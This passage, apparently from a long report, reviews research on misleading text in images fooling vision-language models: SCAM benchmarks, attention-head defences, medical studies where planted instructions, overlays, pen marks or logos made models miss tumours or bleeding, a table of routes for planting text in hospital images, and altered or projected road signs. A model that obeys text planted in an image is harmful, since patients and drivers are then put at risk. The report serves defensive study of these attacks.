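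The new model got 45.5% of the photos with handwritten notes right, against 54.7% for the original. Part of that difference is a general decline, because accuracy with blank notes also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%. Writing on the notes therefore lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both models, 44 points in the new one and 42 in the original. The two models scored almost equally on two older sets of attack photos.

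The experiment was small, with one language model, two encoders and no tuning of the training settings, and the researchers cite other work in which a specially hardened encoder did make LLaVA more robust. Still, the experiment shows that an encoder's own SCAM score is a poor predictor of how a system containing that encoder will behave.

### Limits of the SCAM results

The two-choice format could exaggerate the problem. Offering "taxi" as an answer draws attention to the word, and a model asked for a free description might have replied "a clock with a note that reads taxi". But the test could also understate the effect in a clinic, because it pairs unrelated words with everyday objects that the models recognise almost perfectly. A faint shadow on a scan gives a model much weaker visual evidence than a clock does, and "no fracture" is more believable on an X-ray than "taxi" is on a wall.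 SCAM's results can't show whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a clinic overall.

All the words are English, and the main results rest on one plainly worded question. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had earlier found that a similar addition helped LLaVA 1.5, so whether a warning helps seems to depend on the model, the wording or the task.

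The newest model in the SCAM results is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the four in the Cisco study also date from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since replaced many of these models, and the results in the table vary too widely to support a guess about how their successors would perform.

### What an attention head does

The encoder studies below explain the error by opening up the model, and they all concern a component called an attention head.

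CLIP's usual image encoder, a vision transformer, keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image. It also keeps one extra list, called the class token, which belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the image. Layer by layer, the encoder adds information from the patches to the class token, and CLIP uses the final version to compare the image with the captions.

An attention head is one of several units in each layer that move this information. To update the summary token, a head gives every patch a weight between 0 and 1, gives another weight to the summary token itself, and makes all the weights add up to 1. It then adds this sum to the summary token:

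added information = a₀x₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here a₀ is the weight on the summary token, a₁ to aₙ are the weights on the patches, and each x is what the head extracts from the corresponding token. Training shaped each head separately, so heads differ in what they extract and how they set the weights.

If the word "taxi" covers 4 of the 256 patches in the clock photo and a head puts a weight of 0.2 on each of the four, the word gets 80% of the head's total weight and the clock has little effect on the head's output. When a photo contains no text, the same head can put most of its weight on the summary token itself and so pass on very little about the image.

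### Finding the heads that carry text

*Dyslexify* describes a search for such heads in five CLIP models of different sizes. The researchers printed the name of a wrong category on each photo in ImageNet-100, a standard collection of photos in 100 categories. They then trained two simple classifiers, known as probes, on the summary token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word.

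The probes identified the object with gradually increasing accuracy from layer to layer. Their accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the encoder, and passed 99% by the final layer in all five models. The rises came in the steps where attention heads add information. The processing steps between them tended to lower the probes' accuracy, so the researchers concentrated on the heads.

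To find out which attention heads were responsible, the researchers took 10,000 photos that contained little text and printed words along the bottom. For each head and photo, they divided the attention weight on the text patches by the weight on all patches. Most heads put no unusual weight on the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The probe for the printed word began to improve rapidly only after those heads.

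To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers manually moved weight in the selected heads from the patches to the summary token. The printed words then had less influence on CLIP's answer. When they moved weight back to the patches, the influence grew.

One head with an especially high score also responded to ordinary photos in which nobody had planted text. The photos that triggered it contained watermarks and copyright notices. The same head thus responds to both typographic attacks and incidental text, as one would expect if the model has simply learned to read.

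### Switching the heads off

The method repairs the model without retraining it. It ranks the heads by their text score and switches them off one at a time, replacing what each head adds to the summary token with zeros. A head stays off only if this improves accuracy on the photos with false words. The search ends when the total loss of accuracy on ordinary photos would reach one percentage point or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

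The table gives the results that *Dyslexify* reports for ImageNet-100, from the smallest model to the largest.

| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photos, before and after | Photos with a false word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9%, 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9%, 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1%, 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7%, 68.8% |
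| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9%, 78.6% |

ViT-G gained the most, 22.06 percentage points. Printed words had lowered its accuracy by about 36.5 points, so switching off 29 heads recovered some 60% of the loss. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the model, or through heads that it needs for ordinary photos. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographed sticky notes, so the method works on more than a few printed fonts. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than a point on nearly all tests, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points at telling aircraft apart.

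The price is reading. On a test of recognising printed words, the repaired ViT-L fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, and the other models lost between about 9 and 31 points. The researchers accept that such a model is the wrong choice wherever text is useful. That rules out reading road signs, and probably any X-ray software that relies on side markers. (Blurring the text before the image reaches the model, a defence from outside the model, actually scored higher on the photos with false words for all five models.)

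### The skin-lesion trial

Skin photos are a more promising case, since a diagnosis seldom depends on text in the picture. *Dyslexify* tests WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions, on images from four collections with false diagnoses printed on them.

On ISIC 2019, where the model chooses between "benign" and "malignant", printed text cut accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the text-carrying heads brought it back to 70.9%. On a second collection, of melanoma images, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1% and recovered to 81.4%. On the other two collections, accuracy was only 32.0% and 35.7% even without printed text, and switching off the heads recovered only about a third to a half of the loss. On images without printed text, switching off the heads changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in three collections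 and raised it by 4.5 points in the fourth.

A model trained for medicine can therefore inherit CLIP's weakness, and a repair that barely lowers accuracy on clean images can remove much of it. But the trial involved no patients or doctors, and overall accuracy counts calling a melanoma benign the same as sending someone with a harmless mole for a biopsy, though the first error is far worse. A clinic would need to know how many melanomas the repaired model still missed.

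### A more precise search, and a much smaller gain

An attention head's weights show where its information comes from but not what that information is, so a head that puts weight on a patch of text might be responding to its colour or sharp edges. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a search that considers both the source of the information and its content.

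They treat a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that a head can output. Since nobody knows beforehand which direction stands for written words, they draw thousands of random ones and check which respond to text. For each direction, they calculate how much a patch contributes:

contribution = A × (V − F)

A is the head's weight on the patch, V is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the weighted average of V over all patches. The formula is derived from how F would change if the head slightly raised its weight on that patch. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one patch's weight lowers the others', so F rises only if that patch's V is above F. With A = 0.2, V = 1 and F = 0.3, the patch contributes 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14. A patch with V = 0.3 would contribute nothing, however large its weight.

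The researchers add text to photos at known positions and calculate what share of each head's positive contributions comes from the text. They list the heads whose share stands out from others in the same layer. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled photos and takes under a minute on one graphics processor, while *Dyslexify* requires labelled photos and a new accuracy test for every head it tries.

Across five CLIP models, Liu and colleagues' method averaged 71.7%, 78.7% and 74.7% accuracy on the three sets of sticky-note photos. Dyslexify, an older method, averaged 67.0%, 67.6% and 70.1% when they reran its search with the same small number of photos. They report an average advantage of 6.1 points, which includes a fourth test. But Dyslexify's designers had used more data than this rerun did. Compared with Dyslexify's originally published results on the three photo sets, the new method's advantage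 is about 4.6 points, and for ViT-L Dyslexify was ahead on two of the three.

Liu and colleagues then applied their search to the vision encoders of seven open vision-language models. They used RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, where the model has to answer from the rest of the picture.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
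| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 1.1 points |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% | 0.2 points |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 1.5 points |

These gains look small next to the 8 to 36 points that the same method achieved on CLIP, and one model did not improve at all, although the abstract describes the gains as substantial. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 0.6 points, but a hospital or carmaker would notice little benefit from the method. The models are also from 2025, so the study doesn't extend the evidence to a newer generation. In two of the three families, the largest model tested was less accurate than a smaller one, which is another reason not to rely on model size for protection.

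The likely explanation is that most vision-language models pass the image patches themselves to the language model, which can read the word from them directly. In CLIP, everything has to pass through the summary token, so a few heads form a bottleneck. *Dyslexify* lists this as a limitation of its method, which protects only the summary token. Liu and colleagues switched off the chosen heads for all patches, but to find those heads they had to use the first patch in place of a summary token, and it may be a poor substitute. The failed encoder swap fits this explanation, because CLIPA's good score came from a single representation of the whole image, which LLaVA doesn't use.

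### What these studies cannot show about closed models

All this work requires access to a model's internals. A probe needs the summary token at every layer, and switching off an attention head requires changing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to GPT-4o and Claude but do not release the models, so outside researchers can only send an image and read the answer.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points on SCAM, but it is not known why the loss was so small. The model may have a better encoder or a stronger language model, or OpenAI may have trained it on images with misleading labels. Training on labels like those in SCAM might not help with a caption on a surgical video, while a general ability to separate text from scene probably would. Results from open models are weak evidence here, since the same repair helped some of the seven that Liu and colleagues tested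 and did nothing for another, even though all seven share the same basic layout.

The company that built a closed model could run these internal tests, but outsiders couldn't check the results. A hospital that buys access can still compare the model's answers on its own images with and without the words those images normally carry, and repeat the comparison whenever the model is updated. If the model fails, the hospital can alter the image, reword the question or buy a different model, but it can't switch off attention heads inside the model.

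## Experiments on medical images and surgical video

GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when a handwritten note appeared in a household photo, the best result of the twelve vision-language models in the SCAM tests. Those tests couldn't settle whether a model would do worse on a scan. An earlier version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, gives some reason to think so. When researchers showed it images of confirmed cancers along with a planted instruction, it failed to report the cancer in 89% of its answers. (The comparison is loose, because an instruction is not the same thing as a false label.)

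### Planted instructions and missed tumours

The 89% comes from *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), which used images from 18 patients whose cancers were easy to see and confirmed under the microscope. Three patients provided each kind of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy, and stained tissue. Each model had to describe the image using a fixed template. The planted text was an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy.

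Some of the text was in the typed question, some was in the image, and some was in another image that the model received just before. Text in the image sat in an area next to the scan, so it did not hide the tumour. The control images had the same area without words. The paper counts 594 attacks, but the group sizes it gives for the miss rates add up to 509 attacked answers.

| Model (2024 version) | Tumours missed, no planted text | Tumours missed, planted text | Increase |
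|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February) | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 17% | 57% | 40 points |
| GPT-4o (May) | 22% | 89% | 67 points |
| Reka Core (May) | 41% | 92% | 51 points |

The last column gives the increase over the baseline in percentage points. Clusmann and colleagues call this increase the attack success rate, so their rate already allows for baseline error (they give 33% for Claude 3 Opus rather than 35%). Even without tampering, the models miss between 17% and 41% of conspicuous tumours, which makes them unfit for clinical use.

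Some of the planted text was dark grey on black, the usual background of a radiology image, and some was tiny. The researchers describe both kinds as not obvious to a human observer. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed this text about as readily as large, clear text. Low-contrast text affected the Claude models less than clear text did. The miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But 14% is well below Claude 3 Opus's 35% miss rate with no planted text. Faint text is very unlikely to have improved the model's performance, so the gap probably reflects how much these rates can vary with only 18 patients.

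The same caution applies to the differences between kinds of image. The average increase was 32 points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for tissue slides, but each figure is based on only three patients. Samples this small can show little more than that the attack worked to some degree on every kind of image.

Two simple countermeasures did little to stop the attacks. Adding a reminder about medical ethics to the question cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it didn't protect the other three models. Using a second copy of the model, instructed to look for malicious content, didn't protect them either.

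### False reports on healthy brains

Every image in the oncology study contained a tumour, so the study could measure missed tumours but not false alarms. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) measured both in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. They gave ten vision-language models 600 brain MRI studies and asked whether each showed a tumour. Their five conditions included clean images, images with a visible radiology report written into them, images with text that people can't see, and defensive prompts, which they call "immune prompting".

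The table shows medians across the ten models. The false-alarm rate is the share of tumour-free scans on which a model reported a tumour. For clean images, it is calculated as 1 minus the reported specificity (the share of tumour-free scans that the models got right), which was 0.59.

| Condition | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.69 | 0.41 | – |
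| Visible false report | – | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hidden text | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Hidden text with defensive prompts | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Of 100 people with no tumour, a typical model would wrongly report a tumour in 41 of them when the images were clean, in 84 when the images contained hidden text, and in all 100 when they contained a visible report. Visible text had this effect on all ten models. With hidden text, the defensive prompts reduced the typical model's false alarms from 84 to 67, but three models still reported a tumour on every tumour-free scan.

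With 600 scans, the main concern is now the weak baseline rather than the sample size. The models were wrong on nearly a third of the clean images. They found 79% of the tumours in those images, so they were not guessing, but a model may rely more on a written report when its reading of the image is uncertain.

It is also partly reasonable for a model to rely on the visible report. A radiologist who found a colleague's report attached to a scan would take it seriously, and would usually be right to, but would also look at the scan. A false-alarm rate of 1.00 means that the scan no longer affected the model's answer for people without a tumour. When the text is hidden, there is also no chance for a person to read the same report and question where it came from.

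### Surgical video under six conditions

Video adds time to the problem, since false text can appear for a single frame or for a whole operation. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short clips, most of them 30 seconds long, from public collections of keyhole operations and colonoscopies. The models had eight tasks:

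- spotting a gauze sponge, a needle or a specimen bag inside the patient (three tasks)
- detecting bleeding
- detecting polyps
- naming the phase of the operation
- rating the surgeon's handling of tissue
- scoring the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the anatomy that surgeons want before they cut anything in a gallbladder removal

The task of scoring the critical view used 30 clips, and every other task used ten. The false text looked like a status line from other detection software. It appeared in a half-transparent black box in the top right corner and indicated, for example, that the software was active and had found no polyp. Unlike the text in the oncology study, it was a false label and contained no instruction. The researchers also tested typing a false statement into the question instead of placing it in the video. They ran every test three times in February 2026, on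 model versions from February 2024 to June 2025.

| Condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-o4-mini-high | Qwen 2.5-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false text | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| False statement in the typed question | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Overlay in the first frame only | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Overlay in the last frame only | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
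| Overlay in the first half | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Overlay throughout | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust model, but its score still fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the overlay stayed on screen throughout. Its output sometimes included a warning that the watermark did not match the video. The abstract describes GPT-o4-mini-high as the most vulnerable, but under the full-length overlay it lost 41 points, fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro (52) and Qwen 2.5-VL (54). It ended at 0.24 partly because it had the lowest starting score. It did, however, perform worst when the overlay appeared only in the last frame.

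False text in just one frame of a 30-second clip, which has 750 frames at 25 frames a second, lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's score by 21 to 26 points. This is probably because models often process only a sample of a video's frames, so the frame with false text may be one of only a few dozen that the model receives. In a hospital, a caption could therefore cause errors even if it appears only briefly.

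Baseline performance varies widely between tasks. Without false text, all four models recognised at least 80% of the bleeding clips, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL scored only 43% and 40% on tissue handling. Averages over the eight tasks therefore combine tasks that a model could do before the attack with tasks that it already couldn't do.

All four models are general-purpose and not approved for clinical use. Zhang and colleagues note that a few surgery-specific models exist but aren't publicly available for full testing. The newer Gemini lost 30 points, compared with 52 for the older one, which is encouraging, but two models from one company are too few to show a trend.

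### Bleeding, in both directions

A more detailed test focused on bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. Each clip had overlaid text that was wrong about whether there was bleeding.

| Model | Bleeding recognised, no text | Bleeding recognised, false "no bleeding" | "No bleeding" correct, no text | "No bleeding" correct, false "bleeding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
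| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Ten clips, each run three times, gave 30 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.77 means that it recognised the bleeding in 23 of 30 answers and missed it in 7, whereas it had missed none before. On the clips without bleeding, its false alarms rose from 3 in 30 answers to 10. Both scores fell by 23 percentage points, so the text misled this model about equally in both directions.

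The two false texts have unequal consequences because most of an operation passes without notable bleeding. Suppose software based on Gemini 2.5 Pro checks 1,000 clips, of which 50 show bleeding, and performs as it did in the test. Without false text, it finds all 50 bleeds and raises 95 false alarms. If "no bleeding" appears on the 50 bleeding clips, it misses about 12 of them. If "bleeding" appears on the other 950, false alarms rise to about 315. A missed bleed is the more serious error, though the surgeon is watching the same video and may well see the blood. The extra false alarms harm nobody directly, but a team that hears one every few minutes will probably start to ignore the alarm, even when the bleeding is real.

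These rates are rough because one clip that a model gets wrong in all three runs lowers its score by 10 points. The 23-point falls therefore amount to little more than two clips each.

The researchers also disguised the text on the bleeding clips. One version resembled a routine readout from operating-room equipment, such as the gas flow during keyhole surgery, and the other was in small red letters. With the readout, GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy was 0.50, the same as with the plain overlay. Qwen 2.5-VL scored 0.58 with the readout and 0.88 with the red letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 and 0.87. Zhang and colleagues write that disguised text caused clinically relevant declines in every model. That is fair for GPT-o4-mini-high and Qwen 2.5-VL but overstated for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0.93 means two wrong answers in 30. They also conclude that a person watching the screen is not a sufficient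 safeguard, which is plausible but would need to be tested on people as well as models.

### Why step-by-step reasoning helped one model and hurt another

In a last test on the bleeding clips, before judging whether there was bleeding, the models had to describe the colour of what they saw, whether fluid was flowing, where it came from and how much there was. A model that has just written "red fluid is flowing from a vessel" should be less likely to conclude that nothing is bleeding.

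The steps seem to have worked roughly that way for Qwen 2.5-VL, whose share of correct verdicts under the false overlay rose from 42% without them to 67% with them. GPT-o4-mini-high's share fell from 50% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 57% to 70%, an improvement that the paper doesn't discuss.

The accuracy of the observations offers an explanation. With the false overlay on screen, Qwen 2.5-VL still got the colour and the source right 87% of the time, so it had true statements on which to base its verdict. GPT-o4-mini-high was right about flow only 37% of the time and about quantity only 33%. The false text had already distorted its observations, and its verdict followed from them. Writing out the steps helps when they add evidence from the picture, but steps that restate the caption give the model several apparent reasons for the wrong answer instead of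 one.

Even with no overlay, GPT-o4-mini-high recognised fewer of the bleeds when it went through the steps (73%) than when it answered directly (80%), so part of the harm was unrelated to the false text. The overlay lowered recognition by 36 points with the steps and 30 points without them, a difference of about two answers in 30. The gain for Qwen 2.5-VL is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

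Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text corrupts the model's perception rather than just overriding its final decision. Their results could also reflect how the model writes its observations: once it has taken "no bleeding" from the caption, it may describe little flow and a small quantity to match. In the driving tests on Nvidia's Alpamayo models, changes in the written reasoning were also a poor guide to changes in the car's behaviour. Descriptions of colour were affected least, but this doesn't settle the question, because some red is visible in most operations and a model can report it without reporting a bleed.

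### When a second tool reads the same words

Separate software might catch errors that a model's own reasoning misses. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coupled or Independent?*, using photographs of skin lesions. In their system, one tool outlines the lesion, and BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model, finds the five most similar photos in a collection with known diagnoses. A vision-language model then uses the photo and the retrieved cases to decide whether the lesion is cancerous. The majority diagnosis among the five photos serves as a second opinion, and a disagreement with the model's decision would raise an alarm.

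The researchers placed faint text contradicting the true diagnosis on the lesion in 344 test images from 206 patients. They pooled the results of two models and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cancers and the accuracy on non-cancers. The text lowered balanced accuracy from 74% to 38% without the software tools and from 77% to 25% with them, so the tools made the outcome worse. Blurring and compressing the photos instead lowered it only to between 66% and 68%. LLaVA-Med, the model with medical training, gave confident wrong answers slightly more often than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

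How often the second opinion was also wrong depended on how the software resized the photo before searching for similar cases. Cropping the photo to the lesion kept the text large enough for BiomedCLIP to read, while shrinking the whole photo made the letters too small. In one example, the letters were 9.1 pixels high after cropping and 2.6 after shrinking, and the encoders begin to respond to the meaning of text at roughly 6 to 10 pixels. Neutral text of the same size, contrast and length, in the same place, didn't shift the encoder towards either diagnosis. The meaning of the words therefore mattered, and covering part of the lesion was not enough to explain the effect.

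With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong opinions always agree. A comparison can therefore catch an error only when one of the two is right:

share of errors a comparison can catch = one wrong / (one wrong + both wrong)

With cropping first, both opinions were wrong in 55 of every 100 cases and just one was wrong in about 22. Of the cases with at least one wrong opinion, the share with just one was therefore 22 / (22 + 55), or 29%. With the whole photo, the figures were 35 and about 46, and the share was 57%. The two arrangements are almost equally accurate on clean photos, so a hospital that tested only on those would have no reason to prefer either. A second set of photos, from Argentina, showed the same pattern.

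Under attack with cropping first, the models' average stated confidence was still 0.86. In a clinic, the doctor would see a confident answer, a second opinion that agrees with it, and similar cases to back it up, and all three could come from the same few words on the photo. (If the text was in the margin of the photo, both opinions were wrong in at most 9% of cases, because cropping removed it and shrinking made it illegible.)

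### Labels and logos on pathology slides

Hospitals also put text into images themselves. A pathologist may write on a glass slide in pen, noting the size of a tumour or how many lymph nodes contain cancer, and the writing becomes part of the image when the laboratory digitises the slide. *A pen mark is all you need*, a December 2024 preprint by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, examines how common this is and how it affects a model. The study later appeared in the journal NEJM AI, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden that co-led it.

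At five German institutions, 18.1% of slides carried pen marks. Two thirds of the marked slides, or about 12% of all slides, had readable text. In nine groups of slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive, an average of 11.6% were marked, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Some of the writing, such as case numbers and institution names, is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

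The researchers added labels in computer-generated handwriting to the emptiest part of 42 slides. The models had to give the stage of a bowel tumour, count the lymph nodes with cancer, or identify a mutation in a thyroid tumour. Each slide appeared with a true label, with a false label and without a label. A second experiment used 30 slides of prostate or ovarian cancer, and the models had to choose which of five organs the tissue came from. The only text was in the logo of an invented hospital, either the "National Prostate Cancer Center" or the "National Ovarian Cancer Center".

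| Model (2024 version) | No label | True label | False label | No logo | Matching logo | Wrong logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% |

(The "no label" column is calculated from the results for the three tasks, weighted by the number of slides.)

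The drop in accuracy understates how much the logo affected GPT-4o. The model scored only 18% without a logo, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five organs, so the wrong logo could lower its accuracy by only 18 points. Its accuracy was 100% with the matching logo and 0% with the wrong one, which means its answers always followed the logo, whatever the tissue. An instruction to look only at the tissue and ignore labels hardly helped. Across all tasks, every model's accuracy stayed below 7% when the labels and logos were false.

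The models' score of 0% makes copying the pen label look less defensible than it is. A label usually records what a pathologist has already found, and most labels are true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about 61% of the time from the tissue alone, so it would be right more often by copying the label if more than 61% of labels are true. But hospital staff can already read the labels on their own slides. They would want a second reader to catch the occasional wrong diagnosis, and a model that copies the label would repeat the error.

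Copying labels also undermines the tests a hospital might use to choose a model. If the test slides come from the hospital's own archive and carry true labels, a model that can barely interpret tissue may score close to 100%. The researchers had asked the models to flag anything suspicious, but the models flagged falsely labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones only in the mutation task.

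### Scanner marks and hospital markers as shortcuts

The invented logos are a test of a wider problem, in which a model learns to rely on a mark that happens to occur with a diagnosis. Suppose one hospital treats mostly severe cases and its X-rays carry a distinctive marker. A model trained on them can score well by linking the marker to severe disease, but it will then overestimate how ill anyone with that marker on their X-ray is, even if no text in the image is false. Clusmann and colleagues list ultrasound settings and QR codes with patient information as other possible cues of this kind.

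There is less direct evidence on radiology markers than on pathology labels. *Dyslexify*, which showed in a trial on skin lesions that a medical CLIP model can inherit the weakness to printed words, also examined a version of CLIP for chest X-rays. Printed words were easier to detect in that model's internal representation than in the skin model's. *Dyslexify* suggests that the "R" markers common in X-ray training data may be the reason. If so, ordinary hospital practice trains such models to respond to text. However, the finding doesn't show that the X-ray model used the markers to make a diagnosis.

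### Text beside the image

Typed text that accompanies an image can also outweigh the picture, even when the image contains no words. According to *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), clinical vision-language models often overlook visual cues in favour of the written report.

Some models may not need the image much. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit that covered parts of chest X-rays to test whether models' answers depended on them. Models that received only text were about as accurate as many that also received the X-ray, since the name of a finding gives some indication of how likely it is. Only models whose answers depended on the image performed as well as radiologists.

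Both problems are relevant here, although neither is caused by text in an image and a filter that removes words from pictures would not prevent them. In the surgery study, a false statement in the typed question impaired performance about as much as an overlay shown throughout the clip, which suggests that a model's susceptibility to text doesn't depend much on how the text is presented. Systems that draft radiology reports also routinely read earlier reports and clinical histories, so a false sentence in an old report can easily reach them.

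### Who could alter a scan or a video feed

The table lists the main ways for misleading text to get into a medical image. The first three need someone with bad intentions.

| Route | Who could put text there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans from an outside clinic, on a disc or a server | A malicious insider, or anyone who handles the file on the way | One file, before it reaches the hospital |
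| A browser window in which a doctor consults a model | Someone who gets a malicious browser extension installed | One staff computer |
| The link between a surgical camera and the model | A criminal or state-backed intruder | A position inside the network during the operation |
| Writing on a slide | Laboratory staff | Only their normal work |
| Logos, settings and markers | Equipment makers, radiographers | Only their normal work |

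Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images on unprotected CDs or DVDs, and that a browser extension could change what a doctor sends to an outside model. Neither route requires access to the model or knowledge of how it works. Tampering with surgical video is harder because the attacker has to intercept the video between the camera equipment and the computer that runs the model during the procedure.

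The better objection to these scenarios is that most criminals would have little reason to plant text. Someone who can alter a scan can also delete it or swap it with another patient's, and someone inside a hospital's network can lock the whole system and demand a ransom, which pays better than causing a wrong diagnosis. Planted text is harder to notice, because the hospital keeps running and a missed tumour looks like an ordinary software mistake. That might appeal to a person who wants to hurt a particular patient, or to a state that wants to cause harm undetected. Zhang and colleagues concede that there is little evidence about how common such attacks are.

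In their pathology preprint, Clusmann and colleagues called deliberate attacks hypothetical for the time being, because no vision-language model was licensed as a medical device, and judged a clinician's scribble "a far more realistic threat". The licensing argument has weakened since 2024, because unlicensed models now draft tens of thousands of radiology reports a day in a trial. The comparison still looks right, since about one slide in eight at the German institutions has readable writing on it, put there without malicious intent.

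The survey of slides did not measure how often the writing is wrong. If one readable label in 200 were false or out of date, 10,000 slides would include about 1,200 with readable text and 6 with a misleading label. A model that was right on 98% of unlabelled slides would make around 200 mistakes of its own on the same number of slides. Mistakes caused by the misleading labels would be far fewer but the hardest to catch, because the model's answer would match what a colleague had already written on the slide. An attack could be much worse if someone altered every image from one outside clinic at once.

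The researchers used stored images and no doctor acted on the models' answers, so no patient was harmed or helped. In clinical use, a wrong answer, such as a missed tumour in the oncology study, could delay treatment or lead to a needless operation. How often that would happen depends on who reads the answer and what else that person looks at.

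## Experiments on cars, drones and mobile robots

In the medical experiments, a wrong answer could do no harm until someone acted on it, but a machine steered by a model may act before anyone has seen the model's answer. Researchers were misleading car cameras with altered road signs well before carmakers began to use language models, and those experiments give some idea of how well laboratory results predict what happens in a real car.

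### Altered signs and older cameras

In the best-known case, the security company McAfee put a short piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras of two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85 mph. In a driving test, the cruise control began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before the car reached 85. This happened only with an early version of the cruise control and only after the driver had double-tapped a lever. A 2020 vehicle with a newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not seem to make the mistake, though McAfee calls its testing of that vehicle very limited. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's camera systems in 2016, so the finding mattered mainly for cars already on the road.

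Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel produced a similar error without touching a sign. In Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow street. The Mobileye device in a passing Renault then changed the limit it reported to the driver from 30 to 90 km/h. The device only informs the driver, so the car did not speed up.

Only the Renault case is a typographic error in the sense used here. Its device read the number correctly but failed to recognise that the sign was only light on a wall, whereas the Teslas misread an altered digit.

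*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands, using stickers with computed patterns that earlier studies had designed to stop a camera from detecting a stop sign or speed limit sign. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies.

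Part of the explanation is that these cars remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to fool the camera every time it could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to fool it only once. If the camera gets n looks and the attack works with probability p on each, then in the simplest case, where the looks are independent:

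chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance that a fake sign registers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten looks, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each look keeps it hidden throughout in only 35% of cases. If a fake sign works 10% of the time on each look, the car detects it at least once in 65% of cases. Successive looks at the same sign are not fully independent, so the true figures would be less extreme. But memory that protects a car from a missing sign still makes it more vulnerable to a false one, which matters here because misleading text is usually added to a scene.

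### What a model that reads sentences adds

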